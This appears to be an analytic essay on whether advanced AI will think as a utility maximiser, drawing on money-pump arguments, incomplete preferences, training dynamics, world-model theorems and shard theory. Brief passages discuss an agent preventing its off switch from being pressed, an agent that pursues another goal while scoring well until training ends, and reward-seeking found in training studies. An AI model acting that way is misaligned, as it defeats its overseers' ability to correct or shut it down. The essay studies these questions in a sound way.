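The policy never requires the agent to choose something it likes less than an available alternative, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can see the offers coming. Suppose the policy rules out X because the agent earlier turned down something better, and leaves only Y, which the agent likes even less. By transitivity, Y is also worse than what the agent turned down, so the policy rules out Y too. Every option at that point would then be worse than one the agent could have had earlier, and an agent that can see the offers coming would have avoided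 getting there.

Readers found one flaw in the policy's wording. Suppose an agent turns down a modest prize for a very good lottery ticket, and the ticket loses. The policy would then forbid the agent from accepting a prize slightly smaller than the one it turned down, which is absurd. Thornley amended the policy so that it applies only if no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice.

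*Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, argues the opposite, that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies. Wentworth had earlier defended agents that have incomplete preferences and trade only for something they strictly prefer. But suppose such an agent holds A (the egg) and could swap it for B, then swap B for A+ (the egg plus a dollar). It refuses the first swap because it doesn't prefer B to A, so it never gets the extra dollar. Thornley agrees that this agent follows a dominated strategy, but blames the trading rule. An agent that looked ahead would see A+ at the end of the sequence and make both swaps.

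### Objections to the case against completeness

Some comments on Thornley's post object only to its title, since theorems about coherent agents plainly exist, but others challenge its argument. Yudkowsky offered to supply the missing theorem by swapping goods that the agent can't compare in whichever direction completes a money pump, on the assumption that the agent wouldn't object. Thornley's policy gives the agent a reason to object. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that is incoherent but not dominated, and pointed out that an agent can be dominated by passing up free money as well as by losing what it has. Thornley gave the egg-and-album pattern again, and other readers asked Yudkowsky how that agent was dominated, but the thread contains no worked answer.

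A more troublesome objection is about foresight. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it may take C, then pay a cent to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, when it could have had A for free at the start. Thornley replied that an agent that knew about the later offers would see that taking C leads to A minus two cents, and would choose A. But real agents often don't know what offers are coming, and Thornley had become less convinced that advanced AI would know. If it doesn't, the money pump seems to work. Even then, it exploits a failure of transitivity, so it doesn't count against simpler gaps, which are compatible with transitivity.

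Other readers doubted that a capable AI would have many gaps in its preferences, since it could think harder about an important choice between the egg and the album until it preferred one. One reader challenged Thornley to describe an intelligent and useful system with incomplete preferences that didn't seem foolish. Another suggested three: a system for which ranking everything would take too much computation, one that imitates human values and copies their gaps, and one trained to do nothing in situations unlike its training. The last is close to something developers might want. These examples don't show that gaps are likely, but Thornley's argument requires only that a capable agent can have them without being worse off.

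Another worry is that the agent will come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Once it has turned down A for B, it must act as if it prefers B to A−. After enough such choices, it might have no freedom left. Thornley accepts that this could happen in principle, but it may take a very long time or never happen.

Sami Petersen examined the worry formally in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Petersen's agent follows a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. It looks ahead at the plans still open to it, discards any that are worse than another open plan or than a plan it could have followed earlier, and may choose freely among the rest. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, whether or not it knows how chance events will turn out. The proofs don't require full transitivity, only that the agent's preferences never form a cycle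 that contains a strict preference.

Petersen also asks what happens if the agent discovers new choices. If these lead only to outcomes it already knew about, the agent stays as free as before. If they lead to new outcomes, it can lose some of that freedom, but only up to a limit. Suppose the outcomes fall into five groups, and the agent can compare outcomes within a group but never across groups. However many choices it faces, its choice among at least five outcomes will always remain arbitrary.

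In the first comment on the post, apparently written by Wentworth, he argues that this misses the point. Petersen's agent picks a plan at the start, then acts just like an agent with complete preferences that favoured that plan. If the plan involves preventing its off switch from being pressed, it will do so as persistently as any maximiser would. Petersen replies that the important question is which plans the agent was free to choose at the start. A mule that can't compare hay with water may walk to the hay, and we can predict where it will stop once it is on its way, but that doesn't show that it preferred hay.

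Both are partly right. An observer who sees only one run can fit a utility function to it. But if the observer could start a hundred copies of the agent from the same point, some might take the egg and others the album, and the split might stay the same even with a dollar added to the egg. If the copies were utility maximisers that had been indifferent between the egg and the album, they would all take the egg with the dollar.

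An agent with gaps in its preferences might not think by maximising a single utility. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) shows that if we drop completeness from a standard set of axioms, a set of expected utilities represents the agent's preferences instead of just one. The agent prefers one option to another only when every member of the set ranks it higher. An AI that worked this way would predict outcomes, score them and weight the scores by probability, but it would use several scales that never combined into one. It would be a capable planner and a counterexample to the thesis that advanced AI will think by maximising utility.

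Bales doubts that Thornley's objection succeeds when the aim is only to model an AI's behaviour. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works in that case, but doesn't argue the point in detail.

### Agents that stick to a plan

Money pumps for the other axioms also depend on how the agent treats its own past. A *resolute* agent chooses a plan at the start and carries it out even if it would later prefer to do something else. If the player with the switch is resolute, it still prefers the 45% chance of $5 million before the coin toss and pays a cent for it. But when the coin comes up tails, it leaves the switch at B and keeps its second cent. It has bought the lottery it wanted at a price it was happy to pay. Yet it still prefers A in the first choice and B in the second, so no utility function over sums of money fits its preferences.

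Even an agent with circular preferences can avoid a sure loss by refusing any trade that would complete the circle. Petersen calls resoluteness the easiest way to guarantee that an agent avoids sure losses, because a resolute agent never carries out a plan that looked worse than another at the outset.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who has written a book on money pumps, argues against this way out on the grounds that only the options still ahead can affect whether a choice is rational. On that principle, an agent choosing between A− and B does nothing wrong by taking A−, even though it once turned down A. Gustafsson uses this principle to build a stronger pump, in which incomplete preferences compel the agent to take a loss.

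Perhaps rational agents ought to ignore the options they have turned down, but the argument about AI needs the premise that advanced AI will in fact ignore them. Thornley sees little reason to believe this, because remembering those options would protect the AI from loss without making it give up anything it wants. One reader pointed out that it would use some memory. A resolute agent has to give up more than Thornley's agent does. To stick to its plan, the player with the switch must give up a certain million for a gamble that it no longer wants, whereas Thornley's policy applies only when the agent's preferences leave more than one option open.

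### Would an AI bother to avoid exploitation?

Bales grants the argument more than Thornley does and still finds that it fails. There is no money pump for continuity, only something close to one. An agent that violates continuity may pay a cent to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same amount to avoid a 1% risk or a one-in-a-billion risk. The agent never suffers a guaranteed loss, and although its behaviour looks extravagant, it is not obviously foolish. An AI that considered the suffering of infinitely many people infinitely bad would behave this way.

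For the axioms that do have money pumps, Bales asks whether avoiding the pumps is worth the trouble. An AI loses nothing from a weakness that nobody exploits, and to exploit one, a trader would have to know the AI's preferences, have the right goods to offer, and want to take advantage. Such a trader would usually have easier methods, such as lying or knowing more about the market, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against these.

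Avoiding money pumps also has disadvantages. It takes effort that developers could instead spend on making the AI better at spotting fraud. If the AI describes the world in fine detail, maximising expected utility exactly takes an impossible amount of computation. This is true even if the AI only acts as if it maximised, because some process still has to produce the right choices. An AI that designs its own successor faces another problem. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make the successor's preferences transitive, it has to remove one of these, and it might make the successor prefer A to C. The successor would then pay to replace C with A, even though its maker prefers C.

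Bales adds some evidence from institutions. Many company boards decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board has circular preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent. Boards face heavy competition and still use majority voting, presumably because circular preferences rarely do them much harm. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a board is a group of people who disagree, and an AI's designers might remove circular preferences from a network more easily than shareholders could replace a board.

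Bales still accepts that the risk of exploitation will push AI towards approximating a utility maximiser, mostly in the situations it is likely to meet and especially where someone might take advantage of it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) also finds some pressure in this direction, but neither says how strong it is.

### A result about choices

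The argument still shows that an agent will choose as an expected-utility maximiser would if its preferences are about a fixed set of outcomes, it can rank all the lotteries over them, and its rankings satisfy the other three axioms. The threat of loss gives an AI a reason to approximate this behaviour where losses are likely and it has no easier way to protect itself.

Both the condition and the conclusion concern what the agent would choose. In the discussion of Thornley's post, a reader called Lucius insisted that decision theory treats an agent as a black box and doesn't cover what happens between information going in and a decision coming out. Lucius meant this as a defence of the theorems, since an agent that makes up its preferences as it goes along might still behave like a maximiser. Thornley replied that we need to know at least what the preferences are about. When an agent keeps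 paying to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla, we can expect it to change its behaviour if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about sequences of trades. Neither of them thinks the theorems reveal how the agent decides.

Yudkowsky's essay describes a hospital administrator named Robert, who has $100 million to spend and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he pays $1 million to save one life but turns down a chance to save another for $100,000, he could save more people by moving money from the expensive option to the cheaper one. If no such change would save more lives, we can describe his spending as though he put a consistent price on a life. He might accept every option below $500,000 per life and reject every option above $600,000, with none in between, so $510,000 and $590,000 would fit his record equally well.

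As Yudkowsky notes, this doesn't show that Robert has any such figure in his head. He may think it wrong to put a price on a life, and just keep adjusting the budget until he can't find a way to save more people.

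## What could carry the argument from behaviour to thought?

If Robert can spend consistently without ever putting a price on a life, then coherence alone doesn't show that an advanced AI will calculate with such a price when it makes decisions. At least four other arguments in the debate could support that claim. They start from the need to solve new problems, the limits of memory, the pressures of training, and the need to settle conflicts between aims.

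### Solving problems nobody has solved

Habits come from practice, so they cover only situations like the ones an agent has practised in. Much of the value of an advanced AI would come from doing things nobody has done before. According to the argument from novelty, an AI can do this only by thinking up possible solutions, predicting how each would turn out and keeping the ones that score best.

In Arbital's example of how far such predictions can reach, a chess move wins a game, the game wins a tournament, and the prize money pays for a rented car that someone drives to the supermarket to get milk. Nobody does this out of habit, so an agent that finds the plan has to follow a chain of causes through several unrelated subjects and choose the plan because it gets milk.

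If the argument is sound, an advanced AI will predict results and choose by a score when it works on unfamiliar problems. But the score can be very simple. A program that looks for a proof has to recognise a complete proof, and one that looks for a route has to recognise the destination. Each can score its results as 1 for success and 0 for failure, and neither can compare the value of a proof with the value of a route. A practical search also needs a way to estimate which unfinished attempts are promising, but that estimate can be specific to the problem too.

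The premise about habits is also weaker than it looks, because a large network's habits can extend to cases it has not seen. For example, a network that has learnt to add can add two numbers it has never seen together. Many new problems likewise combine familiar parts in an unfamiliar way, and an amortised policy may handle them without search. The argument depends on problems whose structure is new, and nobody knows how many of those remain for a system trained on a large share of what people have written.

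Planning can also develop in a system that has no separate planner. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, describe agents that had to find food and survive in simulated landscapes. The agents were networks with memory but no built-in model of the world to plan with. They still learnt to explore systematically, remember patches of food and, in the researchers' judgement, plan ahead implicitly. This supports the idea that demanding environments produce planning, but the agents planned only for food and survival, so they provide little evidence about whether a planner will value everything on one scale.

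### Small programs

A robot that has to travel between 1,000 places, any of which might be its goal, could use a table listing the right move for every combination of place and goal. That table needs 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 entries. If there are four possible moves from each place, a map of where every move leads needs only 4,000 entries, plus a statement of the current goal. If the robot also has to handle goals like "visit the library, then the bank", there are a million such goals and the table needs a billion entries, but the map stays the same size. Blocking one corridor requires two corrections to the map and may require thousands to the table.

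The argument from compression is that no agent has room for the table, so a very general agent must contain something more like the map, with a separate goal and a procedure that works out moves from the two. The procedure can also be compact. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks there is a fairly general account of how beliefs and desires relate to choices, so we don't need separate rules for people who want money and people who want coffee. Expected utility can serve as that account, as long as we put no limits on what people may desire. Schwarz is discussing how people should choose, but an engineer building an agent with limited memory might also prefer one rule to many.

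If this argument succeeds, an AI will probably keep its predictions separate from its goals and use the same decision procedure for many goals. But a planner is only one compact alternative to a table. Suppose the 1,000 places form an open grid of 25 rows and 40 columns. The robot can move up or down until its row matches the goal's row, then do the same with the columns. This rule is an amortised policy that covers all million cases in a few lines, without a map or a search, and it takes up less room than the map would. If the grid were full of walls, the rule would fail and it would make sense to store a map again. Compression favours whichever method captures the regularities of the world, and that method is a planner only in some worlds.

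Simplicity matters in training, but training doesn't simply select the smallest program, because it moves to more complex policies when they perform better. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) presents a theory that reinforcement learning moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible result. In experiments with a small grid world, training went through distinct stages in which regret fell sharply as complexity rose. The paper's measure of complexity depends on how regret changes when the policy changes slightly, so it doesn't tell us whether planners generally count as simple.

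### What training selects for

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about alignment, has defended the idea of wrapper minds with an argument about training. Let R be whatever training rewards. Training keeps adjusting an agent until it does well by R. If the training situations are simple, a set of habits is good enough and the adjustments stop. But if the situations are extremely varied, any habit or drive that aims at something merely correlated with R will do badly in some of them, and training will correct it. Ruthenis concludes that only an agent that represents R and explicitly pursues it will do well by R in every situation.

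Ruthenis adds that training will sometimes put the agent in situations where it has few resources and can barely succeed. Any effort it spends on something other than R then lowers its score, so training gradually removes its other aims. Ruthenis claims that this pushes the agent towards becoming a wrapper mind, but doesn't expect a clean one to result, and thinks the process may stop partway, as it did in humans.

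Readers objected that a clever agent might want something other than R, work out what R is, and score well until training ends. Training couldn't distinguish it from an agent that wanted R. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to give an AI a particular goal, but it does little to weaken the thesis that advanced AI will think by maximising utility, because an agent that schemes to achieve another goal may be maximising utility too.

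A more damaging objection is that a bundle of context-bound drives that does well in every training situation also needs no further correction. Training could settle on such a bundle just as it could on a wrapper mind, so the possibility of settling on a wrapper mind doesn't show that training tends to produce one. Ruthenis answered that a bundle that always served R would behave like an R-maximiser, and that one that didn't would score worse. But if two designs behave alike, training can't select between them by how they think, except perhaps through differences in size or speed.

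Ruthenis then gave a version of the argument that relies on memory. If the training world is so varied that the habits it requires won't fit in the agent's memory, the agent has to produce new ones as it goes. It must therefore contain something that generates habits, and Ruthenis thinks this generator would have to govern the agent's drives and be able to edit or suppress them. A reader asked why the generator couldn't be a tool of the drives instead. The drives might activate it in unfamiliar surroundings, keep the habits it produced, and then operate as before. The argument doesn't rule this out. Such an agent would plan well whenever it had to, but its plans would serve whichever drives were active at the time.

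Ruthenis accepts that humans are not wrapper minds, since we keep switching targets, but thinks that whenever we solve a problem, we do it essentially as a wrapper mind would. This is much easier to defend than the claim that our target stays the same from one problem to the next.

More recent work tries to measure what training selects for. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

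Simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts at tasks, spread evenly over 10 environments. A trick that works in only one environment has 1,000 chances to prove useful. If the attempts are spread over 5,000 environments instead, it has only two chances. A strategy that works everywhere has 10,000 chances in both cases. *Physics of RL* finds, in a toy model, that reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the training is varied enough.

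The experimental evidence is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI used synthetic documents to teach versions of OpenAI's o3, each from a different stage of one training run, that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect.

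If varied training does favour general strategies, that helps the thesis, because a motive active in every environment is closer to a lasting goal than a drive active in only one. But a strategy can be general without being a motive. For example, arithmetic is useful almost everywhere, but an agent can be good at it without wanting anything in particular. Even an agent that always seeks reward might lack a common scale for comparing rewards from different tasks. If it does one task at a time and gets a separate score for each, it never has to decide how many points for writing code are worth one point for chemistry.

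### Settling conflicts between aims

An AI with more than one aim has to deal with conflicts between them. Suppose it wants to build a factory quickly and cheaply, and will spend up to $1,000 to save a day but no more. Its choices then maximise

U = −cost in dollars − 1,000 × days taken.

We can write even a flat rule this way if the results of each option are certain. An AI might refuse to ever break the law and otherwise choose the cheapest plan. If no plan costs more than $1 billion, we can describe its choices by removing the days from U and subtracting 2 billion for every broken law.

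In fact, any complete and transitive ranking of a finite list of options fits some function. Give each option a score equal to the number of options on the list that the AI ranks no higher than it, including the option itself. If the AI prefers A to B, then everything that counts towards B's score also counts towards A's, because the ranking is transitive. A also counts towards its own score but not towards B's. So A always gets the higher score. (To cover gambles as well, we would need the other axioms from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.)

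This proves that a description exists, but we assigned the numbers in it. The law-abiding AI may cross out the illegal plans and sort the rest by cost, without ever giving a broken law a penalty of 2 billion.

The argument is stronger when combined with the one from compression. An AI with 20 aims that stored a separate exchange rate for every pair would need 190 rates. If it gave each aim a weight on a common scale, it would need only 20 numbers, and the exchange rates would automatically be consistent. Markets use money for much the same reason. This is probably the best case for a common scale, but it applies only if the AI often has to trade many aims off against each other. An AI that ranks its aims by importance, or treats most as limits it must not cross, can also settle conflicts with very little memory.

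### Theorems that recover a world model

The closest mathematical result to the missing step is about predictions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learnt how its environment works, however its designers built or trained it.

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The agent always sees which state it is in, every state can be reached from every other, and the probabilities never change. A tester gives the agent a goal, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and the agent responds to each situation with a definite action. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals the agent has to achieve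 in sequence. For every goal up to some depth n, where n is greater than 1, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so an agent with δ = 0 does as well as possible.

A tester who knows only how the agent responds to goals can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For example, if P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, being able to achieve goals of depth 51 guarantees an estimate within 0.1 of the truth, and depth 5,001 guarantees one within 0.01. If the agent's chance of success is only half the best possible, the goals must be about twice as deep for the same precision.

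The tester gets the estimate by offering the agent choices that work like bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of attempts. The agent's goal is to try the door ten times and have it open either at most r times or more than r times, and its first action commits it to one of these. A perfect agent bets on more than r if r is 6 or less, and switches to at most r when r reaches 7. The tester can work out roughly how reliable the door is from the value of r at which the agent switches.

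Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. A second theorem shows that the goals must take several steps. If an agent only has to achieve goals that its next action can achieve immediately, a tester can't work out the probabilities even from perfect behaviour.

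The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information needed for a world model, which is less than the phrase "contain world models" can suggest. Richens and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't show the agent uses that information to plan. A gigantic table of correct moves would satisfy the theorem, since a tester could reconstruct the map from it.

We can infer even less from the theorem about an evaluator. The tester supplies the goals, and the agent either achieves a goal or doesn't. With only two possible results, maximising expected utility is the same as maximising the chance of success. The bets therefore show that the agent's choices are sensitive to probabilities, but the agent doesn't need to judge how much better one success is than another to make them.

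### Could a theorem recover the goal as well?

Planning derives behaviour from a goal and a model of the environment. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the goal from behaviour and the environment, and the theorem infers the environment from behaviour and the goal. Inferring both the goal and the model from behaviour would be more useful for the thesis, but Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety* that this is impossible without further assumptions, because many combinations of goal and model fit the same behaviour. Elliott's two agents, for example, disagree about a coin but make all the same choices.

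Later theorems have extended the result in other directions:

- Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, covers agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment. An agent can't avoid learning about its world by randomising. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller range of goals is enough.
- Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires agents to do well only on average. When they can't see everything, they need a memory that keeps track of what is probably true. If their tasks come in separate blocks, they also need some separation between the corresponding information.
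- *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much we learn about an environment from being told that a policy is the best one for a given reward. It makes no claim about the form in which an agent holds this information.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, start from an agent's value estimates instead of its actions. In a maze with one goal, the estimate for each place may depend only on its distance from the goal, so two places at the same distance look alike. Estimates for several goals can tell them apart, just as distances from several landmarks can fix a position on a map. The researchers trained a simulated robot arm to reach four target positions, then extracted a model of the arm's movements from its value estimates. By planning with this model, they could make the arm reach particular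 speeds almost as well as possible, although it had been trained only on positions. This is good evidence that value estimates can hold a detailed world model. But the method takes the rewards as given and applies to agents that already have value estimates, so it assumes that the agent has an evaluator.

No published theorem seems to show that a capable agent must have an evaluator of its own. Nayebi points out that no theorem about what capable agents must have can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. In these theorems, the tester changes the goal and sees whether the agent can still succeed. To show that an agent needs values of its own, a theorem would probably have to leave the goal unstated and vary what the agent must give up to get different things. Even then, a theorem about behaviour alone would show only that the values could be calculated from the policy.

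### The cost of calculating

The arguments so far mostly leave out how much computation thinking takes. Levine calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of the standard picture of agents as utility maximisers. An agent with four possible actions at each step has more than a trillion ways to act over 20 steps, before counting the different ways the world might respond. Good planners don't check every sequence, but even the robot with a map may have to examine thousands of moves to find its next one, while the robot with a table needs one look-up.

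In the 1990s the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard called *bounded optimality*. An agent is bounded optimal if its program does at least as well in its environment as any other program its machine could run. We need a utility function to compare the programs, but the best program doesn't have to contain one and could even be a lookup table.

Suppose an agent can find an option worth 10 by careful calculation, but the delay reduces its value by 3. A rule of thumb immediately finds an option worth 8, so the agent does better by following the rule. In an unfamiliar situation, where the same rule finds an option worth only 4, the agent should calculate. If it can tell with little effort which kind of situation it is in, the best program uses both methods. This example supports the novelty argument in unfamiliar situations, where that argument is strongest,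 but it also implies that even an ideal machine would often not think by maximising utility.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple rules can be better than elaborate calculations even if we ignore the time and effort that thinking takes. One such rule, take-the-best, can guess which of two cities is bigger by checking clues in order of reliability and stopping at the first one that favours either city. In tests on 20 real-world data sets, Gigerenzer and colleagues found that this rule predicted new cases slightly better than multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues together. With little data, regression partly fits chance patterns in the sample. Advanced AI will often have far more data than this, so the simple rule's advantage may disappear in many areas. It is most likely to remain where data are scarce, which includes some of the unfamiliar situations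 that the novelty argument relies on.

An agent can also save effort by changing what it scores. Levine describes *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent prefers plans that will probably bring the observations it wants and plans that will teach it something. A standard expected-utility maximiser seeks information only if it can foresee a use for it, and finding those uses takes planning. Valuing information directly is a substitute that takes less computation. The agent still compares plans on one scale, so the need to save effort affects what it scores more than whether it scores.

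Ruthenis responded to worries about how much computation planning takes by saying that it can stop at a high level. A person may decide to make coffee by thinking about the consequences, and leave the muscle movements to habit. Advanced AI could work this way too. The claim that it will make its important decisions by calculating expected utility could still be true if it handled the rest without such calculations, but the high-level decisions would all have to value outcomes on one scale.

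### Planning without one lasting scale

Measured against the five conditions for utility-maximising thought, the arguments get this far:

| Argument | Predicts results | One scale | Weights by probability | Chooses by score | Same scale everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New problems | Yes | Within a problem | If results are uncertain | Yes | No |
| Small programs | In irregular worlds | Weak support | No | Weak support | No |
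| Training | If training is varied | Within a task | Weak support | If training is varied | Weak support |
| Conflicts between aims | No | As a description | No | No | As a description |

The theorems strongly support the idea that a general agent has the information it needs to predict results, and that its choices reflect probabilities. Together, the arguments from memory and conflict give some further support to the idea that an AI pursuing many aims at once compares them on a common scale.

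Together, these arguments make it likely that a very capable AI will plan with a model of the world when a problem is new and important, but not that it will score everything on one lasting scale. For example, an AI could manage the construction of a factory in the morning and a clinic's waiting list in the afternoon, and plan very well for both, without having any rate at which it would trade a day's delay at the factory for a patient's recovery.

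If the two jobs had to share a budget, the AI would need some way to divide the money, and a common scale would be a natural solution. But its employers could set the division themselves and change it every month. The AI would have a lasting scale of its own only if it carried the same exchange rates from job to job, including jobs where nobody had given it any.

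## Would a mind of mixed drives and rules become a maximiser as it reflected?

Even if training leaves an AI without a lasting scale for comparing everything it wants, the AI might build one later. People sometimes notice that two of their habits conflict and decide which should take priority. An AI that could examine its own motives, and perhaps edit them, could do this much more thoroughly. If this process usually ends in a single utility function, advanced AI could come to think by maximising utility even though no training method produces a maximiser directly.

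### Values as a bundle of drives

The main rival picture is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) explains how they think a human value forms. Someone tells a joke, a friend smiles, and the smile sets off a reward in the brain. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to tell the joke. This creates a "shard" for friendship, which influences the person's decisions in similar situations.

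A shard is usually too simple to be an agent, and it doesn't search for plans itself. The mind has one planner and one world model, and the active shards make each plan under consideration more or less likely to be chosen. A baby with one shard for juice and another for playing with adults may keep turning back and forth between the bottle and a face. The original theory didn't define a shard precisely enough for a researcher to find one in a network, so the theory is hard to test.

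Pope said on the podcast AXRP that human values affect both how we compare plans and which plans occur to us. Someone who wants their mother out of a burning building thinks first of firefighters carrying her out, and probably never of an explosion that throws her body clear. If Pope is right, the scores a mind gives plans may leave out much of what it values, because it has had little practice at rejecting plans that never occur to it. A more powerful search might find those plans, and the scores alone might not rule them out.

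### Is coherence unnatural for learned minds?

A LessWrong contributor has used shard theory to argue that "strong coherence" is unnatural for intelligent systems. A strongly coherent system has final goals that never change, and chooses roughly as if maximising the expected value of one fixed utility function over states of the world.

The argument has two premises. The first is that we can't design a highly capable mind by hand and have to find one through a search process such as evolution or machine learning, which produces drives tied to particular contexts. For example, mammals seem to value play and friendship for their own sake, though these drives presumably spread because they helped animals reproduce. The second is that a mind with such drives wouldn't choose to become strongly coherent, because that would destroy most of what it values. The contributor would emphatically refuse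 a pill that turned them into an expected-utility maximiser.

The pill example is less convincing than it seems. Most of us would refuse to care about only one simple thing, but a utility function can be arbitrarily complicated and can give weight to friendship, variety and the freedom to change our minds. One reader proposed asking instead which value-changing pills you would take, and whether they would make you more or less coherent. The reader was willing to take one that weakened an urge that interfered with more important aims. Someone who took many such pills might become much more coherent without ever making coherence a goal.

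Other readers pointed out that humans can't edit their own brains, so our failure to become maximisers is weak evidence about what a mind that can edit itself would do. Even a mind that refused to become a maximiser might build one. The contributor replied that nobody knows how to build a competent maximiser on purpose, but that may soon change once AI systems do the research.

A little survey evidence supports the contributor's view. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked people to rank various entities by intelligence and by coherence, and the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. A single ant was at the coherent end and humans were at the other. But the respondents may have mistaken simplicity for coherence. An ant that feeds its queen might stop if somebody moved it to unfamiliar surroundings, whereas a person with complicated aims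 can often find another way to achieve them.

Strong coherence is also a stronger claim than the thesis that advanced AI will think by maximising utility, because that thesis allows values to change and to be about whole histories. Even drives that depend on context can fit one utility function. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) mentions a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. The creature may simply like red balls more on Tuesdays, in which case it has no conflict to resolve. It would have a conflict only if the value it put on the same ball, received on the same day, depended on where it was when it decided.

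### Drives that get in each other's way

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI able to modify itself would want to resolve such conflicts. An agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources it could have used to get more of what it wants, so it has a reason to make its preferences consistent.

Turner accepts much of this, although he helped found shard theory. He imagines a mind that cares about dogs and diamonds. Its dog drive makes it daydream about dogs at work, so it gets fewer diamonds and spends less time looking after dogs. It would satisfy both drives better if it stopped daydreaming. Turner therefore expects many minds made of shards to settle into something like expected-utility maximisation, given enough time and the ability to modify themselves.

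Suppose that in the park, where the dog drive is strong, the agent pays three diamonds for an extra hour with its dogs that evening. Later, at its desk, where the diamond drive is strong, it sells the same hour for one diamond. It ends up two diamonds poorer, with no extra hour. If it valued the hour at a fixed number of diamonds, it would never make both trades, since the first makes sense only if the hour is worth at least three diamonds and the second only if it is worth at most one.

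Fixing an exchange rate between hours and diamonds solves the problem, but the agent could instead keep both valuations and trade only when the trade isn't a loss by either one. If the hour is worth four diamonds by one valuation and half a diamond by the other, the agent turns down both offers and loses nothing. Its preferences are then incomplete, and it still has no single scale of value. The argument also doesn't determine what the exchange rate should be, so the result may depend on which drives have the most influence when the agent sets it.

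Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, imagines an AI trained to value diamonds. Its drive to acquire diamonds is active in most situations, but its drive to look at them is active only when some are nearby. The AI might therefore stay to look at the diamonds in front of it and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 more. Acquiring those first and looking at the nearby ones afterwards would have satisfied both drives at least as well. In Turner's story, the AI removes such conflicts by combining its drives into one utility function that is active everywhere, which Turner calls a "values handshake".

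The handshake includes only the drives active at the time. In the story, the AI also has a weak drive for human approval, which is active mainly near humans in the setting where it was first trained. If the handshake happened somewhere else, that drive might have little or no effect on the result. A merger that makes the AI more coherent could therefore remove the motives its developers most wanted to keep.

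Turner expects the drives to reject any utility function they can see would lead to a result they find absurd, such as a universe full of tiny objects that barely count as dogs or diamonds. Turner also thinks the agent wouldn't want to spend much computation on situations it didn't expect to encounter. If so, reflection would make the agent approximately coherent in the situations it usually meets and leave conflicts in others. One reader answered that explicit maximisation was the surest way to prevent future conflicts, including unforeseen ones. The reader also worried that the drives might not be clever enough to choose well, or that competition with other AIs might force them to merge before they were ready.

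### A pressure of unknown strength

Grace defends a weaker conclusion than Omohundro's. Shah had shown that any behaviour, even twitching, fits some utility function. Grace answers that an agent can look coherent from outside and still have conflicting preferences inside. For example, two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple are happy to stay. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Both cars stay parked, but we expect the second couple to drive off once they have settled their dispute.

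In a more realistic example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. The program might have been aiming for exactly this sequence of deals. But if its goals are to get the user a good membership and save them money, and it weighs these differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change.

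Grace describes three ways this reason could have an effect. The agent could reform itself, its makers or its training could make it more coherent, or it could lose out to more coherent competitors. In each case, the agent will probably end up as a less conflicted version of what it already was. For example, a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated wish, such as riding a dolphin. The agent would also pursue its aims more forcefully, just as a company wastes less effort under one chief executive than under three who take turns and disagree about everything.

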